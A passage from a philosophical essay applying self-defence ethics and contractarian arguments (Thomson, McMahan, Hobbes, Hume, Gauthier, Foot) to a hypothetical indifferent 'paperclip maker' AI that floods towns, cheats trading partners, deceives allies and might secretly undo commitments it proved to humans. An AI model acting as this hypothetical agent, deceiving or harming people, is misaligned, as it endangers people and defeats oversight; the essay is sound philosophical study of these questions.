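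Otsuka also makes responsibility the test, and in later work he lists three conditions for it: being of sound mind, controlling what one does, and knowing that it is dangerous. The paperclip maker controls its machines and knows that the lake will drown people, but it is unclear whether it is of sound mind. If this means only that it reasons well and isn't deluded, the agent is responsible even if moral reasons mean nothing to it, and the view that protects the man in the well doesn't protect the agent. If a sound mind must be able to understand why drowning people is wrong, an agent that can't understand this isn't responsible, and killing it is like killing a bystander. An agent that understands morality but doesn't care would be responsible on either reading, unless its inability to care counts as an excuse.

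McMahan's view also applies to whoever built the agent. Developers who release a system they know might be dangerous resemble the careful driver more than their system does. When several parties are responsible for a threat, McMahan thinks the most responsible party should bear the whole loss from stopping it if the loss can't be shared. The developers would then have little reason to complain if stopping the dam meant losing their data centre.

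In practice, these philosophers may disagree less about the towns than about the well. McMahan claims that you normally may not kill a nonresponsible attacker to save *one* person, but he accepts that killing an innocent person can be the lesser evil if it saves enough people. If the lake would drown 200 people and the agent counts as one, the towns may destroy the agent on both his view and Thomson's, though on McMahan's view the agent keeps its rights. But if the agent had vastly greater moral status than a human, as Shulman and Bostrom think a digital mind might, letting it build the dam could be the lesser evil.

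Jonathan Quong defends the view that people may give their own lives extra weight, even against someone who isn't liable. On this view, the person in the well may fire, but the falling man may fire back if he has a gun, and a stranger at the top might have no right to take sides. Outsiders might likewise not be allowed to rescue the towns. Thomson rejects the view because she thinks that whatever I may do to save myself, I may also do to save someone I love. If love explains that permission, she says, nobody would be allowed to rescue a man whom no one loved.

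### Necessity and proportionality

Even a person who may use force must limit it. *Proportionality* requires that the harm not be excessive compared with the good achieved. If someone is about to slap you and you can stop her only with a flamethrower, you have to put up with the slap. *Necessity* requires choosing the least harmful way of averting the threat. Thomson says you may not fire at the truck if shouting a warning would make the driver stop.

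Proportionality matters most if the agent wants only the zinc. Thomson thinks you may not kill a thief to save your wallet, even if he is a villain. Steinhoff argues against such strict views in *Proportionality in Self-Defense*, saying that appeals to the supreme value of life can't rule out all lethal defence of property. Losing the zinc would also be worse for people who live off it than losing a wallet. But if the agent has moral status and would leave the towns poor but physically unharmed, destroying it to keep the zinc is much harder to justify than destroying it to prevent a flood.

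"Least harmful" needs a careful definition. Suppose a murderous attacker has you trapped on a ledge. You could push him off, which would break his leg, or jump, which would break your own arm. A broken leg is the worse injury, yet you may surely push him. A common explanation, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy attributes to Lazar and McMahan, is that harm to a liable person counts for less. On this view, people should accept more inconvenience to spare an agent that isn't liable than one that is, because harm to the non-liable agent counts in full.

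Whether killing an attacker is necessary also depends on how likely each option is to save you. If killing him has a 90% chance of saving you and breaking his arm has a 10% chance, killing him seems necessary. If breaking his arm has a 70% chance, this is much less clear.

All these cases assume that the attack is certain. Thomson explicitly leaves open what people may do when an attack is only probable, which is more likely to be the towns' situation. Suppose the agent has done no harm yet, but its purchases suggest a 10% chance that it will build the dam and drown 200 people. The expected number of deaths is 0.1 × 200 = 20. The towns can leave the agent alone, cut its power for a month while engineers inspect its plans, or destroy it.

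| Option | Chance of preventing a real attack | Expected human deaths | Harm to the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0% | 20 | None |
| Pause and inspect | 85% | 3 | A lost month |
| Destroy | 95% | 1 | Its existence |

Suppose the agent matters as much as one person. It is probably harmless, so the towns should treat it as someone who may have done nothing to become liable. Compared with doing nothing, destroying it kills one to save an expected 19, which seems proportionate if people may divert a trolley onto one person to save five. But destroying it saves only two more expected lives than the pause does. That difference is probably too small to justify killing someone who is 90% likely to be innocent, so destroying the agent fails the necessity test even though it may pass the proportionality test.

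The answer changes with the numbers. If the pause would prevent a real attack only 30% of the time, it would leave 14 expected deaths, and destroying the agent would save 13 more expected lives than the pause. If the chance of an attack were 1 in 1,000, destroying the agent would be plainly disproportionate because it would save only 0.19 expected lives, though a month's pause might still be reasonable. If the agent has no moral status, the towns may do whatever is best for people. That would usually mean destroying it, but the pause would still be better if the explosion would also cut off a hospital and kill three patients.

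A calculation like this can justify the towns' actions only relative to their evidence. In the encyclopedia's example, a homeowner has heard that a murderer is on the loose. The murderer's innocent twin rings her doorbell because his car has broken down, and she takes aim at him. On McMahan's view, she isn't to blame, but she is responsible for threatening an innocent man, so he may kill her to save his life. If the towns attack a harmless agent that has moral status, they may likewise make themselves liable to defensive force. That risk is a strong reason to prefer acts that can be undone.

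People can also be responsible for having no gentler option. For example, a man might destroy his stun gun while someone is attacking him, then say he had to use his pistol. Jonas Haeg argues that a defender's earlier choices don't count against him if the attacker is culpable, but make the defence harder to justify if the attacker isn't. If Haeg is right, people who build an agent without any way to pause it will find it harder to justify destroying it later, because the agent isn't to blame.

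### Whether people owe restraint to an agent that shows none

The towns have to consider whether force is necessary even though the agent doesn't, which can seem unfair. Thomson considers the Hobbesian idea that "all bets are off" when someone will otherwise kill you. She replies that anyone who accepts this will find it hard to explain why all bets aren't off whenever you will otherwise die. If they were, a starving prisoner would be allowed to eat a baby.

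People also seem to owe restraint to some who can't return it, such as infants and animals. If a toddler picks up a loaded gun, nobody thinks that others may shoot her because she fails to respect their rights, when they could take the gun away instead. Contractarians, who base morality on mutual advantage, have more trouble explaining this than most other moral theorists.

Blame may affect how much force is justified. In *Self-Defense and the Necessity Condition*, Steinhoff (2015) argues from a principle of reciprocity that culpable aggressors lose certain rights against *unnecessary* force, while innocent aggressors lose only their right against necessary force. On this view, if the towns use more force than they need, an agent that knew its attack was wrong has less ground for complaint than one that did not understand what it was doing. Joanna Firth and Quong think that even a culpable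 attacker keeps a humanitarian right against serious harm that others could easily avoid inflicting.

If the towns have disconnected the agent and it can't hurt anyone, they may not torment it out of revenge, assuming it can suffer. But they don't have to trust it or switch it back on, because it could still be dangerous even though it isn't to blame.

A few philosophers would restrict the towns much further. In *The Resurrection of Radical Pacifism*, Blake Hereth denies that attackers ever become liable to harm. The towns could still build a sea wall or leave the valley. One argument Hereth gives is that our duties to animals lead to conclusions most people would find hard to accept, and that pacifism is the most plausible way to avoid them. Someone who finds those conclusions easier to accept than surrendering to a murderer could reject this argument.

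### Melos

So far the towns have had some chance of winning. Thucydides' *The Peloponnesian War* contains the classic discussion of what to do when there is no chance. Melos was a small island that had tried to stay neutral in the war between Athens and Sparta. In 416 BC Athens and its allies sent 38 ships and about 3,000 heavy infantry there, and envoys went ahead to ask for the island's surrender.

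The Athenians told the Melians that questions of justice arise only between equals, while "the strong do what they can and the weak suffer what they must." They didn't claim to be in the right, and they asked the Melians to think only about survival. If the Melians paid tribute, they would keep their land, and Athens would gain subjects without the trouble of destroying them. Athens was therefore closer to indifferent than hostile, since it preferred to let the Melians live as long as they paid.

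The Melians, barred from arguing about justice, tried to show that decency would be in Athens's interest:

- Everyone benefits from a custom of listening to appeals to fairness, and Athens might need one itself if its empire fell. The Athenians answered that they would take that risk.
- Attacking a neutral island would turn other neutrals into enemies. The Athenians said they worried less about mainland states than about islanders and resentful subjects, who would take Melian independence as a sign of Athenian weakness.
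- It would be cowardly for a free people to give in without trying everything. The Athenians replied that honour is at stake in a contest between equals, and that this was a question of self-preservation.
- The Melians might still win. War is unpredictable, the gods might favour the just side, and the Spartans, who had founded Melos, would surely send help. The Athenians said that hope is a luxury for people who can afford to lose, and that Sparta would never risk a sea crossing against a stronger navy.

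The Melians refused to surrender, and the Athenians built a wall around the city. The defenders twice captured part of the siege lines and brought in grain on one of those raids. But no Spartan army came, more Athenians arrived, and someone inside betrayed the city. After it surrendered, the Athenians killed all the grown men they captured, sold the women and children as slaves, and sent 500 colonists to live there.

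The outcome doesn't prove that the Melians were foolish. Suppose freedom was worth 1 to them, destruction 0, and life under tribute *t*, and that *p* was their chance of keeping their freedom by fighting. Fighting was then the better bet only if *p* > *t*. A Melian who thought paying tribute was 60% as good as freedom would need a better than 60% chance, but one who thought it hardly better than death could reasonably fight at very long odds. The Melian leaders seem to have fought both because they valued freedom highly and because they overestimated *p*, and the Athenians were right to challenge that estimate.

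A small group of Melian magistrates and leading citizens also decided for everyone else, turning down the offer without letting the envoys address the public. Some philosophers think that a person defending others needs their consent, or at least can't justify the force by counting its benefit to anyone who refuses. A woman in Melos who would rather have paid tribute than risk slavery had a serious complaint against the men who fought on her behalf.

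The Athenian argument works only if the weaker side can surrender and would gain something by it. If the paperclip maker would dam the river whatever the towns did, *t* would be close to 0 and the towns would lose little by fighting.

### Whether hopeless defence can be justified

Even if the towns have nothing to lose, force that can't work seems to violate the necessity condition, since force can't be necessary for an end it has no chance of achieving. Under this requirement, called the *success condition*, harming an attacker counts as justified self-defence only if it has some prospect of averting the threat. Husak (2018), in *The Vindication of Good Over Evil*, quotes Suzanne Uniacke's version, which says that someone who doesn't believe his force could fend off the threat to any extent can't justify it as self-defence.

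Daniel Statman argued in *On the Success Condition for Legitimate Self-Defense* (2008) that the success condition leads to an absurd result. He imagined a man called Wayne, surrounded by killers, who has enough bullets to shoot one or two of them before the rest kill him. The condition seems to imply that Wayne must put down his gun and let them kill him. It is hard to believe that he would be wrong to shoot, since the killers are guilty and he is innocent.

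Statman's solution is that Wayne is defending his honour as well as his life. The killers treat him as someone who doesn't matter, and by fighting back he refuses to accept that. His force doesn't save his life, but it meets the success condition because it protects his honour.

Frowe accepts part of this. The Stanford Encyclopedia lists her alongside Statman among those who think that apparently futile force can protect something other than life and limb. But she insists that harm is defensive only if it is a means of averting some threat. She uses this to argue against philosophers who think a guilty attacker is liable to force whether or not it averts anything. Suppose a poisoner has given you a fatal dose and there is no antidote. Stabbing him can't stop him from killing you, so it isn't defence, however much he deserves it. She also criticizes the suggestion that futile resistance is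 justified as punishment.

Appeals to honour may justify too much harm. *Honorable Survivors* (Hereth 2022) discusses Frowe's example of a woman who can't stop a rapist but breaks his wrist while resisting, and reports Joseph Bowen's objection that appeals to honour permit harm nobody should inflict. If honour is worth fighting for, it might justify a man in killing someone he could safely have walked away from. Hereth adds a dilemma. If the woman would lose her honour by not resisting, the view is insulting to every victim who froze or submitted. If she keeps her honour either way, she doesn't need to break the man's wrist to protect it, so the necessity condition isn't met. Statman replied in 2023, but the dilemma seems serious for any view on which a victim's honour depends on fighting.

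The appeal to honour also applies poorly to an indifferent agent. An agent that understands what people are owed and ignores it might insult them as Wayne's killers do, but one that has no idea of moral standing can't deny anyone's standing, any more than a storm can. People might still fight to keep their self-respect or to set an example for each other, but they would be harming a blameless being for the sake of something it never threatened. Edmund Flanigan suggests that futile resistance is a fitting protest against a wrong. Other people can hear a protest even if the attacker can't understand it, but killing something innocent in protest is again harder to justify.

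The success condition hardly matters if the agent has no moral status. The condition protects attackers from pointless harm, and a machine without moral status doesn't need that protection. The townspeople may throw stones at the dam builder even if the stones can't save them, as long as they don't hit anyone else or use time they could spend getting children out of the valley.

### Long odds and refusing to help

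In Wayne's case he can't win, but people facing an unfamiliar mind will seldom know that they can't. If the success condition requires only some chance of success, an act with a 1% chance of working meets it. If everyone will otherwise die, a 1% chance of survival is better than none. Force can also succeed in part. The Melian raid that brought in grain didn't save the city, but it fed people for a while. Blowing up one of the agent's bulldozers might delay the flood long enough for a few families to escape.

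Low odds still matter for proportionality when the attack would harm bystanders. Suppose bombing the agent's headquarters would give the towns a 1% chance of saving 200 people but would certainly kill five cleaners. The towns would be killing five people to save an expected two, and a sincere belief that there is always hope would not justify that.

Refusing to help the agent needs much less justification than attacking it. McMahan discusses a version of the well case in which you have room at the bottom to step aside, and the falling man will die if you do. McMahan says you would be letting him die, because you would only be declining to cushion his fall with your body. You may step aside even if you may not vaporize him. McMahan thinks the same is true if you had moved underneath to save him and then changed your mind before he landed.

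The towns' power station is a similar case. If the agent runs on the towns' electricity, they can stop supplying it. On McMahan's reasoning, this is closer to stepping aside than to killing, even if the agent won't survive without the power. Wrecking a generator that the agent built for itself is closer to using the ray gun. A contract to supply the power would complicate this, though few people would think it obliged the towns to keep supplying an agent that would use the power to destroy them.

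Refusal also doesn't depend on success in the way that violence does. Withholding labour can be a way to bargain, but a miner may have reason to stop work even if the agent has plenty of drills to replace him. The encyclopedia describes a murderer who holds his victim down in a bathtub and pays 110 people to pour in a litre of water each, when 100 litres are enough to drown her. No single helper makes a difference to whether she dies, yet each takes part in killing her, and it seems that she could permissibly kill one of them if that were her only way to escape. A miner who knows what the dam is for, and digs its foundations because somebody else would otherwise do it, is in much the same position as these helpers.

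## Whether morality can rest on self-interest

The towns would need force less if the agent had its own reasons to treat them decently. An agent that gives no weight to their suffering might still treat them well if doing so benefited it. Philosophers since Plato have tried to show that justice benefits the person who practises it. The hardest person to convince has always been someone who can do wrong and escape the consequences, as a superintelligence may be able to do.

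### Justice as a bargain among the weak

In Plato's *Republic*, written in the fourth century BC, the rhetoric teacher Thrasymachus says that justice is the advantage of the stronger. He argues that the rulers of every city make laws for their own benefit and then call it just to obey those laws. Just people therefore serve someone else's interests at their own expense. He thinks the happiest person is the tyrant, whom people congratulate for stealing a whole city.

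Socrates replies that every skill serves the thing it works on. A doctor, as a doctor, aims at her patients' health, so a ruler, as a ruler, must aim at the good of the ruled. Thrasymachus answers that shepherds also look after their sheep, but do so because the sheep will be eaten. His answer also applies to the paperclip maker, which might feed its miners well for as long as it needs them.

Socrates' argument about a gang of thieves is better. Thieves who cheat each other can't carry out a robbery, so even injustice depends on some justice. But this gives a thief a reason to be fair only to the rest of the gang, not to the people they rob, and it gives no such reason to an agent that works alone. Sabidius (2013), who translated this part of the dialogue, points out that Socrates ruefully admits at the end that he still doesn't know what justice is.

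Plato's brother Glaucon then restates the challenge. He doesn't believe it, but he wants to hear Socrates refute it:

1. Doing wrong to others benefits you and suffering wrong harms you, but the harm is greater than the benefit.
2. Most people can't do wrong without also risking suffering it.
3. They therefore agree to do neither, and call this agreement justice.

In Plato's *Republic*, Glaucon describes justice as a compromise between the best thing, which is to do wrong and go unpunished, and the worst, which is to suffer wrong with no power to retaliate. He says a man strong enough to do wrong safely would be mad to accept this compromise. Thrasymachus thinks the strong impose justice, while Glaucon thinks the weak invent it to protect themselves, but on both accounts an overwhelmingly strong agent has no reason to be just.

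Glaucon uses the ring of Gyges to show what people would do if they had nothing to fear. In Plato's story, Gyges, a shepherd who serves the king of Lydia, finds a gold ring that can make him invisible. With its help he seduces the queen, kills the king and takes the throne. Glaucon says that a just man with such a ring would behave no better than an unjust one.

To compare the two lives fairly, he also imagines an unjust man whom everyone admires for his justice, and a just man who is tortured because everyone thinks he is wicked. If justice is worth having for its own sake, the just man must be better off even then.

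In Plato's Republic, Socrates spends most of the dialogue arguing that injustice harms the unjust person by damaging his soul. In a healthy soul, he says, reason controls anger and appetite, whereas a tyrant is a slave to his cravings. That may be true of many human tyrants. But a powerful agent that aims only to make paperclips may have no cravings to control, and all its abilities already work together toward that goal. Plato would probably object that reason rules properly only when it knows what is good. If so, the agent is defective because of its goal, but it would still need some reason to care about that.

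### The Foole and the sensible knave

In the chapter of *Leviathan* titled "Of Other Laws of Nature", a character called the Foole raises the same challenge. Hobbes has him accept that people make covenants, or binding agreements, and that breaking one counts as injustice, but ask why breaking one should be unreasonable when it benefits the person who breaks it. The Foole's best example is winning a kingdom by treachery, a gain so large that the winner can ignore other people's power as well as their disapproval.

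Hobbes's reply covers agreements where the other side has already done its part or a government can enforce the terms. He argues that a reckless act doesn't become reasonable because it happens to turn out well. Nobody can survive alone in a state of war, he says, so everyone needs allies. Someone who breaks an agreement shows that he thinks it reasonable to deceive the people who help him. Others will accept him as an ally only by mistake, and he can't sensibly rely on their mistakes for his safety. Hobbes also argues that an attempt to seize a kingdom will probably fail, and that if it succeeds, it teaches others to do the same to the new ruler.

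This is good advice for most people, who overestimate how well they can keep a secret. But it assumes that the Foole needs allies, which in turn assumes that people are roughly equal. Hobbes says that even the weakest person can kill the strongest, by stealth or by joining with others in the same danger. If the agent can defend itself without help, it has no allies to lose. Unlike Gyges, who has to stay invisible because the king's guards could kill him, the agent could break its word openly, since the towns can't punish it.

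An agent that still needs allies but can deceive them reliably is also a problem for Hobbes. A human cheat who counts on others' mistakes gambles foolishly, but a superintelligence might predict those mistakes accurately. Hobbes does say that people would have to treat each other as equals even if nature had made them unequal, because people who think themselves equal won't make peace on any other terms. But this argument gives a reason for equal treatment only to someone who needs peace.

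Hume's version of the character is more moderate. In the conclusion of *An Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751), Hume argues that most virtues plainly serve our interests, as when friendliness brings us better company or temperance better health. Justice is the one possible exception. A "sensible knave" might see that society needs rules about property and still think that one dishonest act would enrich him without noticeably harming society. He would generally obey the rules but take advantage of every exception.

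Hume admits that it is hard to find an answer that would satisfy the knave. He can only say why most of us wouldn't want to be like him:

- Honest people find treachery repulsive, and value their peace of mind and a clear conscience more than money.
- Knaves often overreach. They mean to cheat only a little and in secret, but then give in to a tempting opportunity and lose everyone's trust.
- Even a knave who is never found out gives up his integrity for "worthless toys and gewgaws", when the best pleasures, such as conversation, study and health, cost almost nothing.

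None of this helps much with the paperclip maker. It may have no conscience, and it values conversation only as a means to an end. Paperclips may seem worthless to us, but they are all it wants. The warning about overreaching is more promising, since a machine can also misjudge its chances, but it loses force as the machine's judgment improves.

Hume never claimed that his account would work for a creature without fellow feeling. Earlier in the same chapter, he says that everyone has at least some benevolence, "some particle of the dove" mixed in with the wolf and the serpent. However weak this feeling is, it makes us prefer what is useful to humanity when all else is equal, but an indifferent agent doesn't have it.

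Hume also imagines a man with full power to shape his own character and asks which desire he would choose as the basis of his happiness. He recommends benevolence, partly because it feels pleasant and partly because it wins people's goodwill. An agent that wants only paperclips won't care about the pleasant feeling, but it might care about the goodwill.

### Constrained maximization

David Gauthier's *Morals by Agreement* (1986) develops this second thought without relying on conscience or the police. It examines which disposition a self-interested agent would choose if other people can partly tell which one it has.

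Suppose two traders agree to exchange zinc for tools, and each has to send a crate before seeing what the other has sent. Either can cheat by sending an empty one. Gauthier sets the best result at 1 and the worst at 0, with two values in between:

| What happens | Value to the first trader |
|---|---|
| She cheats and the other trader doesn't | 1 |
| Both keep the agreement | *u*″ |
| They don't cooperate | *u*′ |
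| She keeps the agreement and the other trader cheats | 0 |

Here *u*″ is greater than *u*′. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by cheating, whatever the other does, but both do worse if both cheat than if both keep the deal.

A *straightforward maximizer* always chooses the act that benefits him most, so he cheats. A *constrained maximizer* keeps fair agreements with people she expects to keep them too, and refuses to cooperate with anyone else. Gauthier also limits what counts as fair. His rule, as quoted in Lehning's *Right Constraints?* (1990), forbids people to worsen others' situation except to avoid worsening their own.

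If everyone's disposition were visible, constrained maximizers would cooperate with each other and nobody would cooperate with the cheats. If dispositions were completely hidden, the cheats would do better. Gauthier thinks people are "translucent", meaning that others can judge their dispositions better than by guessing but not with certainty.

To see when constraint is in a person's interest, let *r* be the share of constrained maximizers in the population, *p* the chance that two of them recognise each other when they meet, and *q* the chance that a constrained maximizer who meets a straightforward one trusts him and is exploited.

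Everyone gets at least *u*′ unless someone exploits them. A constrained maximizer meets another of her kind with probability *r*, and if they recognise each other she gains *u*″ − *u*′. She meets a cheat with probability 1 − *r*, and if he exploits her she loses *u*′. Her expected result is

*u*′ + *rp*(*u*″ − *u*′) − (1 − *r*)*qu*′

A straightforward maximizer gains only when he exploits someone, which raises his result from *u*′ to 1. His expected result is

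*u*′ + *rq*(1 − *u*′)

Constraint pays when her result is greater than his, so when

*rp*(*u*″ − *u*′) > *rq*(1 − *u*′) + (1 − *r*)*qu*′

Dividing both sides by *rq*(*u*″ − *u*′) gives

*p*/*q* > (1 − *u*′)/(*u*″ − *u*′) + (1 − *r*)*u*′/(*r*(*u*″ − *u*′))

The first term on the right compares what a cheat gains by exploiting someone with what honest traders gain by cooperating. The second term measures the danger from cheats, which increases as they become more common. Someone who trusted everybody would have *p* and *q* both equal to 1 and would always do worse than a cheat, because the first term alone is greater than 1.

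In Gauthier's example, *u*′ is 1/3 and *u*″ is 2/3. If half the population are constrained maximizers, *p*/*q* must exceed 3, meaning that constrained maximizers must be more than three times as likely to recognise each other as to fall victim to a cheat. If only a quarter of the population are constrained maximizers, the ratio must exceed 5.

Cooperation adds very little in a made-up case, not one of Gauthier's, where *u*′ is 0.6, *u*″ is 0.65 and *r* is still 1/2. The first term is 0.4/0.05 = 8 and the other is 0.6/0.05 = 12, so *p*/*q* must exceed 20. The table compares the two cases when *p* is 0.8 and *q* is 0.2, which makes *p*/*q* equal to 4.

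| *u*′ | *u*″ | *p*/*q* must exceed | Constrained maximizer gets | Straightforward maximizer gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 2/3 | 3 | 0.433 | 0.400 |
| 0.6 | 0.65 | 20 | 0.560 | 0.640 |

In the made-up case, the constrained maximizer does worse than the cheat and worse than if she had refused to deal with anyone. Both terms are divided by the gain from cooperation, so the argument gets weaker as that gain shrinks. This is a serious problem if the agent is powerful enough to do nearly as well without the towns as with them.

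The formula also assumes that everyone is equally easy to read and to fool. If the agent never misjudged anyone, nobody could exploit it, but it could still gain by exploiting others. With Gauthier's values of 1/3 and 2/3, self-interest would still favour cheating unless people would recognise the agent's honesty more than twice as often as they would fall for its dishonesty. A very good liar would be trusted almost as often as an honest agent, so the ratio of these two rates would be close to 1. People might raise the ratio by studying how the agent works inside, which they can't do with each other.

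### Whether a profitable disposition makes the act rational

Suppose the ratio is high enough, and the agent benefits from being the sort of agent that keeps its word. The towns deliver their zinc on Monday, and the agent has to pay on Tuesday. By then it has the zinc, and paying would use up metal it could turn into paperclips. If nobody would ever find out that it hadn't paid, why should it pay?

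Gauthier argues that agents will often do better if they accept constrained maximization as their theory of what is rational, because others will then make agreements with them. He concludes that the theory is also correct, so keeping those agreements really is rational. Stephen Darwall, in *Rational Agent, Rational Act*, identifies this as the step Gauthier needs. The objection to it is that a theory can be useful to believe even when it is false, and a disposition can be useful to have even when the acts it produces are not.

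In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit describes a case in which it is rational to make oneself irrational. A robber threatens to kill a man's children one by one unless the man opens his safe. The man takes a drug that makes him temporarily irrational, so that threats no longer influence him. Taking the drug is rational. But while it lasts, he says that he loves his children and so asks the robber to kill them. That request is still irrational, even though the disposition behind it is useful.

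Gauthier later narrowed his claim in a way that helps with this kind of case. He held that carrying out a plan is rational only if the agent still expects to do better than if it had never adopted the plan. The agent that pays for its zinc passes this test, because paying for zinc is better for it than having none. An agent fails the test if it threatens to flood a town unless the town surrenders, and then has to carry out the threat at a loss. McClennen also defends sticking to a plan, in *Constrained Maximization and Resolute Choice*. He argues that people capable of resolute choice, who can make a plan and keep to it, do better by their own standards than people who reconsider at every step.

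This is a reasonable defence of planning, but it doesn't fully answer the objection. On Tuesday, the agent would do even better if it had adopted the plan and then broke it. The towns might not care whether paying is rational, as long as they get the money. If the agent can redesign itself so that it will certainly pay, and can prove this to them, they have what they need. They should be less confident if it can secretly undo the change on Monday night.

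### Whether advantage is the right kind of reason

Even a proof that acting justly is always in an agent's interest might not show that morality can rest on self-interest. In Kant's *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), a shopkeeper charges everyone the same price, including children who wouldn't notice if he overcharged them. If he does this only because it is good for business, Kant thinks his conduct has no moral worth. By the same reasoning, there is no moral worth in an agent's buying zinc only because stealing it would cost more.

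Kant distinguishes two kinds of imperative. A hypothetical imperative is a command to do something as a means to what you want, and a categorical imperative is a command to do it whatever you want. Foot notes in *In Defence of the Hypothetical Imperative* that hypothetical imperatives include both rules of skill, such as how to refine zinc, and rules of prudence, which concern one's own happiness. Kant thought moral requirements are categorical.

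Kant tested a principle by asking whether you could will that everyone act on it. Suppose the agent plans to promise payment without meaning to pay. If everyone in need did that, nobody would believe such promises, so the agent relies on a practice that its own principle would destroy if everyone followed it. If Kant is right, the agent has a reason to keep its word even when it could break it without any loss. But the agent wants only its own promise to be false, and it may ask why it should limit itself to principles that everyone could follow.

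In *Does Moral Philosophy Rest on a Mistake?* (1912), H. A. Prichard argues that we shouldn't try to answer a question like this. When duties become irksome, people begin to wonder, as Glaucon did, whether they really ought to do what they had always thought they should. Prichard thinks philosophers have given two kinds of answer and that both fail.

One answer to why we should do our duty is that it will make us happy. Prichard says this makes us *want* to keep our promises but doesn't convince us that we *ought* to. He counts even Plato among the philosophers who made this mistake. If someone persuaded the agent that paying its debts leads to more paperclips, it would start paying without learning anything about what it owes.

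The other answer, that duty brings about something good, fails because we don't think we ought to pay a debt because our creditor will be more comfortable, and sometimes the just act does less good than an unjust one. The duty can't come from the goodness of the act itself either. Prichard says we call an act good in itself because of its motive. If the motive is a sense of duty, the duty must already exist, and if it is something like affection, it makes us want to act but doesn't oblige us to.

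Prichard himself thinks we recognise obligations directly, much as we see that a three-sided figure must have three angles. We may first have to learn more about the situation. For example, we might not see that we ought to give someone a present until we remember that he once did us a kindness. After that, the obligation needs no proof. Prichard concludes that moral philosophy, as people usually understand it, tries to prove something that we can grasp only by moral thinking.

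Prichard seems right that showing an act is profitable doesn't show that it is a duty. But his view is little help when two people claim to see different obligations, and he has nothing to say to an agent that sees none. The towns can tell the agent that it took their zinc and promised to pay. If it understands all this and asks why it should care, Prichard thinks they have already given it every reason there is.

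### Foot's change of mind

Philippa Foot, in *Morality as a System of Hypothetical Imperatives* (1972), argues that the agent might be right to say it has no reason to care. She first distinguishes two uses of "should". If we tell a traveller that he should take a certain train, we take the advice back when we learn that he isn't going where we thought, but if we tell someone that he should keep a promise, we don't take it back when he says he doesn't want to.

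Kant's followers treat this as a sign that morality has a special authority. But Foot points out that etiquette works the same way. Under its rules, a person should answer a third-person invitation in the third person, even if he thinks the rule is silly. A club secretary who tells a member not to bring ladies into the smoking room doesn't withdraw the remark when the member says he is resigning tomorrow. Yet few people think such rules automatically give everyone a reason to obey.

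Foot considers several accounts of what makes morality different and finds none that works. People say that we "have to" do what morality requires, but nothing physically forces us, and the duty isn't supposed to depend on a penalty. She suspects that we talk this way because we were taught morality strictly as children. We can feel bound when nothing binds us, just as we can feel that we are falling when we aren't moving. Someone who rejects morality "can be convicted of villainy but not of inconsistency". He is irrational only if he defeats his own purposes.

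Foot holds that a person can want other people to be well for their own sake, so her view doesn't recommend selfishness. That desire gives the person reasons to help others, and it can give her reasons to be honest even when honesty doesn't benefit her. Foot compares moral people to volunteers who have joined together to fight for liberty and justice. She mentions the citizens of Leningrad, whose shared devotion to their city was all that kept them defending it through a terrible siege. On this view, a caring agent has reasons to spare the towns, while an indifferent agent that robs them does wrong but may have no reason to stop.

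Foot later rejected this view. In *The Grammar of Goodness*, a 2009 interview with Alex Voorhoeve, she says that she had been too quick to assume that reasons depend on desires. Warren Quinn changed her mind by asking why anyone should value practical rationality so highly if despicable acts could be rational. She came to think that a theory of rationality has to be judged by whether it fits with morality, whereas philosophers had usually started with a theory of rationality and tried to show that morality met its standard.

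She supports this with the example of a young smoker who says he doesn't care about getting lung cancer in twenty years. Most people think he is being silly, but if he really doesn't care, a theory that bases reasons on present desires has trouble explaining what is wrong with him. If he instead has a reason to look after his future whether or not he cares about it, it is hard to explain why he has no similar reason to be just.

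Foot's own explanation, in *Natural Goodness* (2001), starts with plants and animals. An owl with poor night vision is defective because owls need to see at night to live as owls do. Humans need courage, temperance and justice to live as humans do, so a person who sees no reason to be just is defective too. When Voorhoeve asks what good it does to call a coolly calculating man irrational, Foot grants that "irrational" may not be the best word, but insists that the man is failing to recognise a reason.

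This later view applies better to Hume's knave than to the paperclip maker, because the knave is human and humans need each other's honesty. Foot's kind of evaluation applies only to living things, and the agent may not be alive. Even if it belongs to a kind with its own way of life, that life may not depend on justice toward people. The smoker example also depends on knowing what counts as looking after oneself, which is much less clear for a machine. Foot might still call the agent's conduct terrible, but she would need a different argument to show that it has a reason to behave better.

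### Conditional duty and conditional compliance

Suppose the towns have sold the agent a year's supply of zinc on credit. Before the bill is due, it invents a drill that makes their help unnecessary. It is easy to confuse two claims about this agreement:

- **Conditional duty:** the agent has a duty to pay only if paying benefits it.
- **Conditional compliance:** the agent will pay only if paying benefits it.

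Someone can accept that the agent will do its duty only when doing so serves its interests, and still deny that the duty itself depends on those interests. Kant and Prichard could agree that this agent will never pay a bill it can safely ignore, and still say that it owes the money. Prichard says that if we pay our bills only because we are afraid of the county court, we have done what we ought, though not in the way that we ought. In 1972 Foot could have added that the agent has no reason to pay the money it owes.

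Self-interested theories of morality are closer to conditional duty, though on Gauthier's view the agent should pay even when cheating would be more profitable this time, as long as the disposition to keep agreements still benefits it overall. If the new drill makes that disposition unprofitable, his argument no longer gives the agent a reason to restrain itself. Hobbes says that keeping covenants is a rule of reason because breaking them endangers us. If the agent can break one without danger, it is unclear whether the rule still applies.

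The difference affects what the towns may say and do. If conditional duty is true, they have no complaint when the agent stops paying, and they have no duty to deliver zinc they promised if they can profit by keeping it. If only conditional compliance is true, the agent wrongs them by not paying, and they may be entitled to compensation or to enforce the debt. Either way, they would be foolish to rely on the agent's sense of duty. Shopkeepers lock their doors at night because some people are honest only when watched, but they still think burglary is wrong.

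The towns have obligations too, and the agent's character may not release them. Hobbes argues that if a fault, such as habitually breaking promises, is enough to excuse us from an agreement with someone, it should have been enough to stop us from making it. Towns that knew the agent was indifferent when they made the deal can't later use its indifference to justify keeping both the zinc and the money. If it fails to pay, or they find out that it is planning to cheat them, that new information gives them a much better reason to stop deliveries.

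## What self-interest secures for the weaker side

In *An Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals*, Hume imagines a species of rational creatures who live among us but are far weaker in body and mind. They can't resist us or make us feel their resentment, however badly we treat them. Hume thinks that kindness, which he calls humanity, would oblige us to treat them gently. But he thinks we would owe them no justice and would not have to respect any claim they made to property.

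Hume bases this on his view that rules of property bind people only where the rules are useful. He gives several examples of situations where they aren't:

- If nature supplied more than anyone could want, nobody would need to own anything.
- If everyone cared about others as much as about themselves, people would share freely without any rules.
- After a shipwreck, survivors may grab whatever will save them, no matter whose it is.
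- A good man who falls among ruffians may defend himself with anybody's sword.

We would gain nothing by respecting the property of creatures who can't hurt us, so Hume thinks justice has no place there either.

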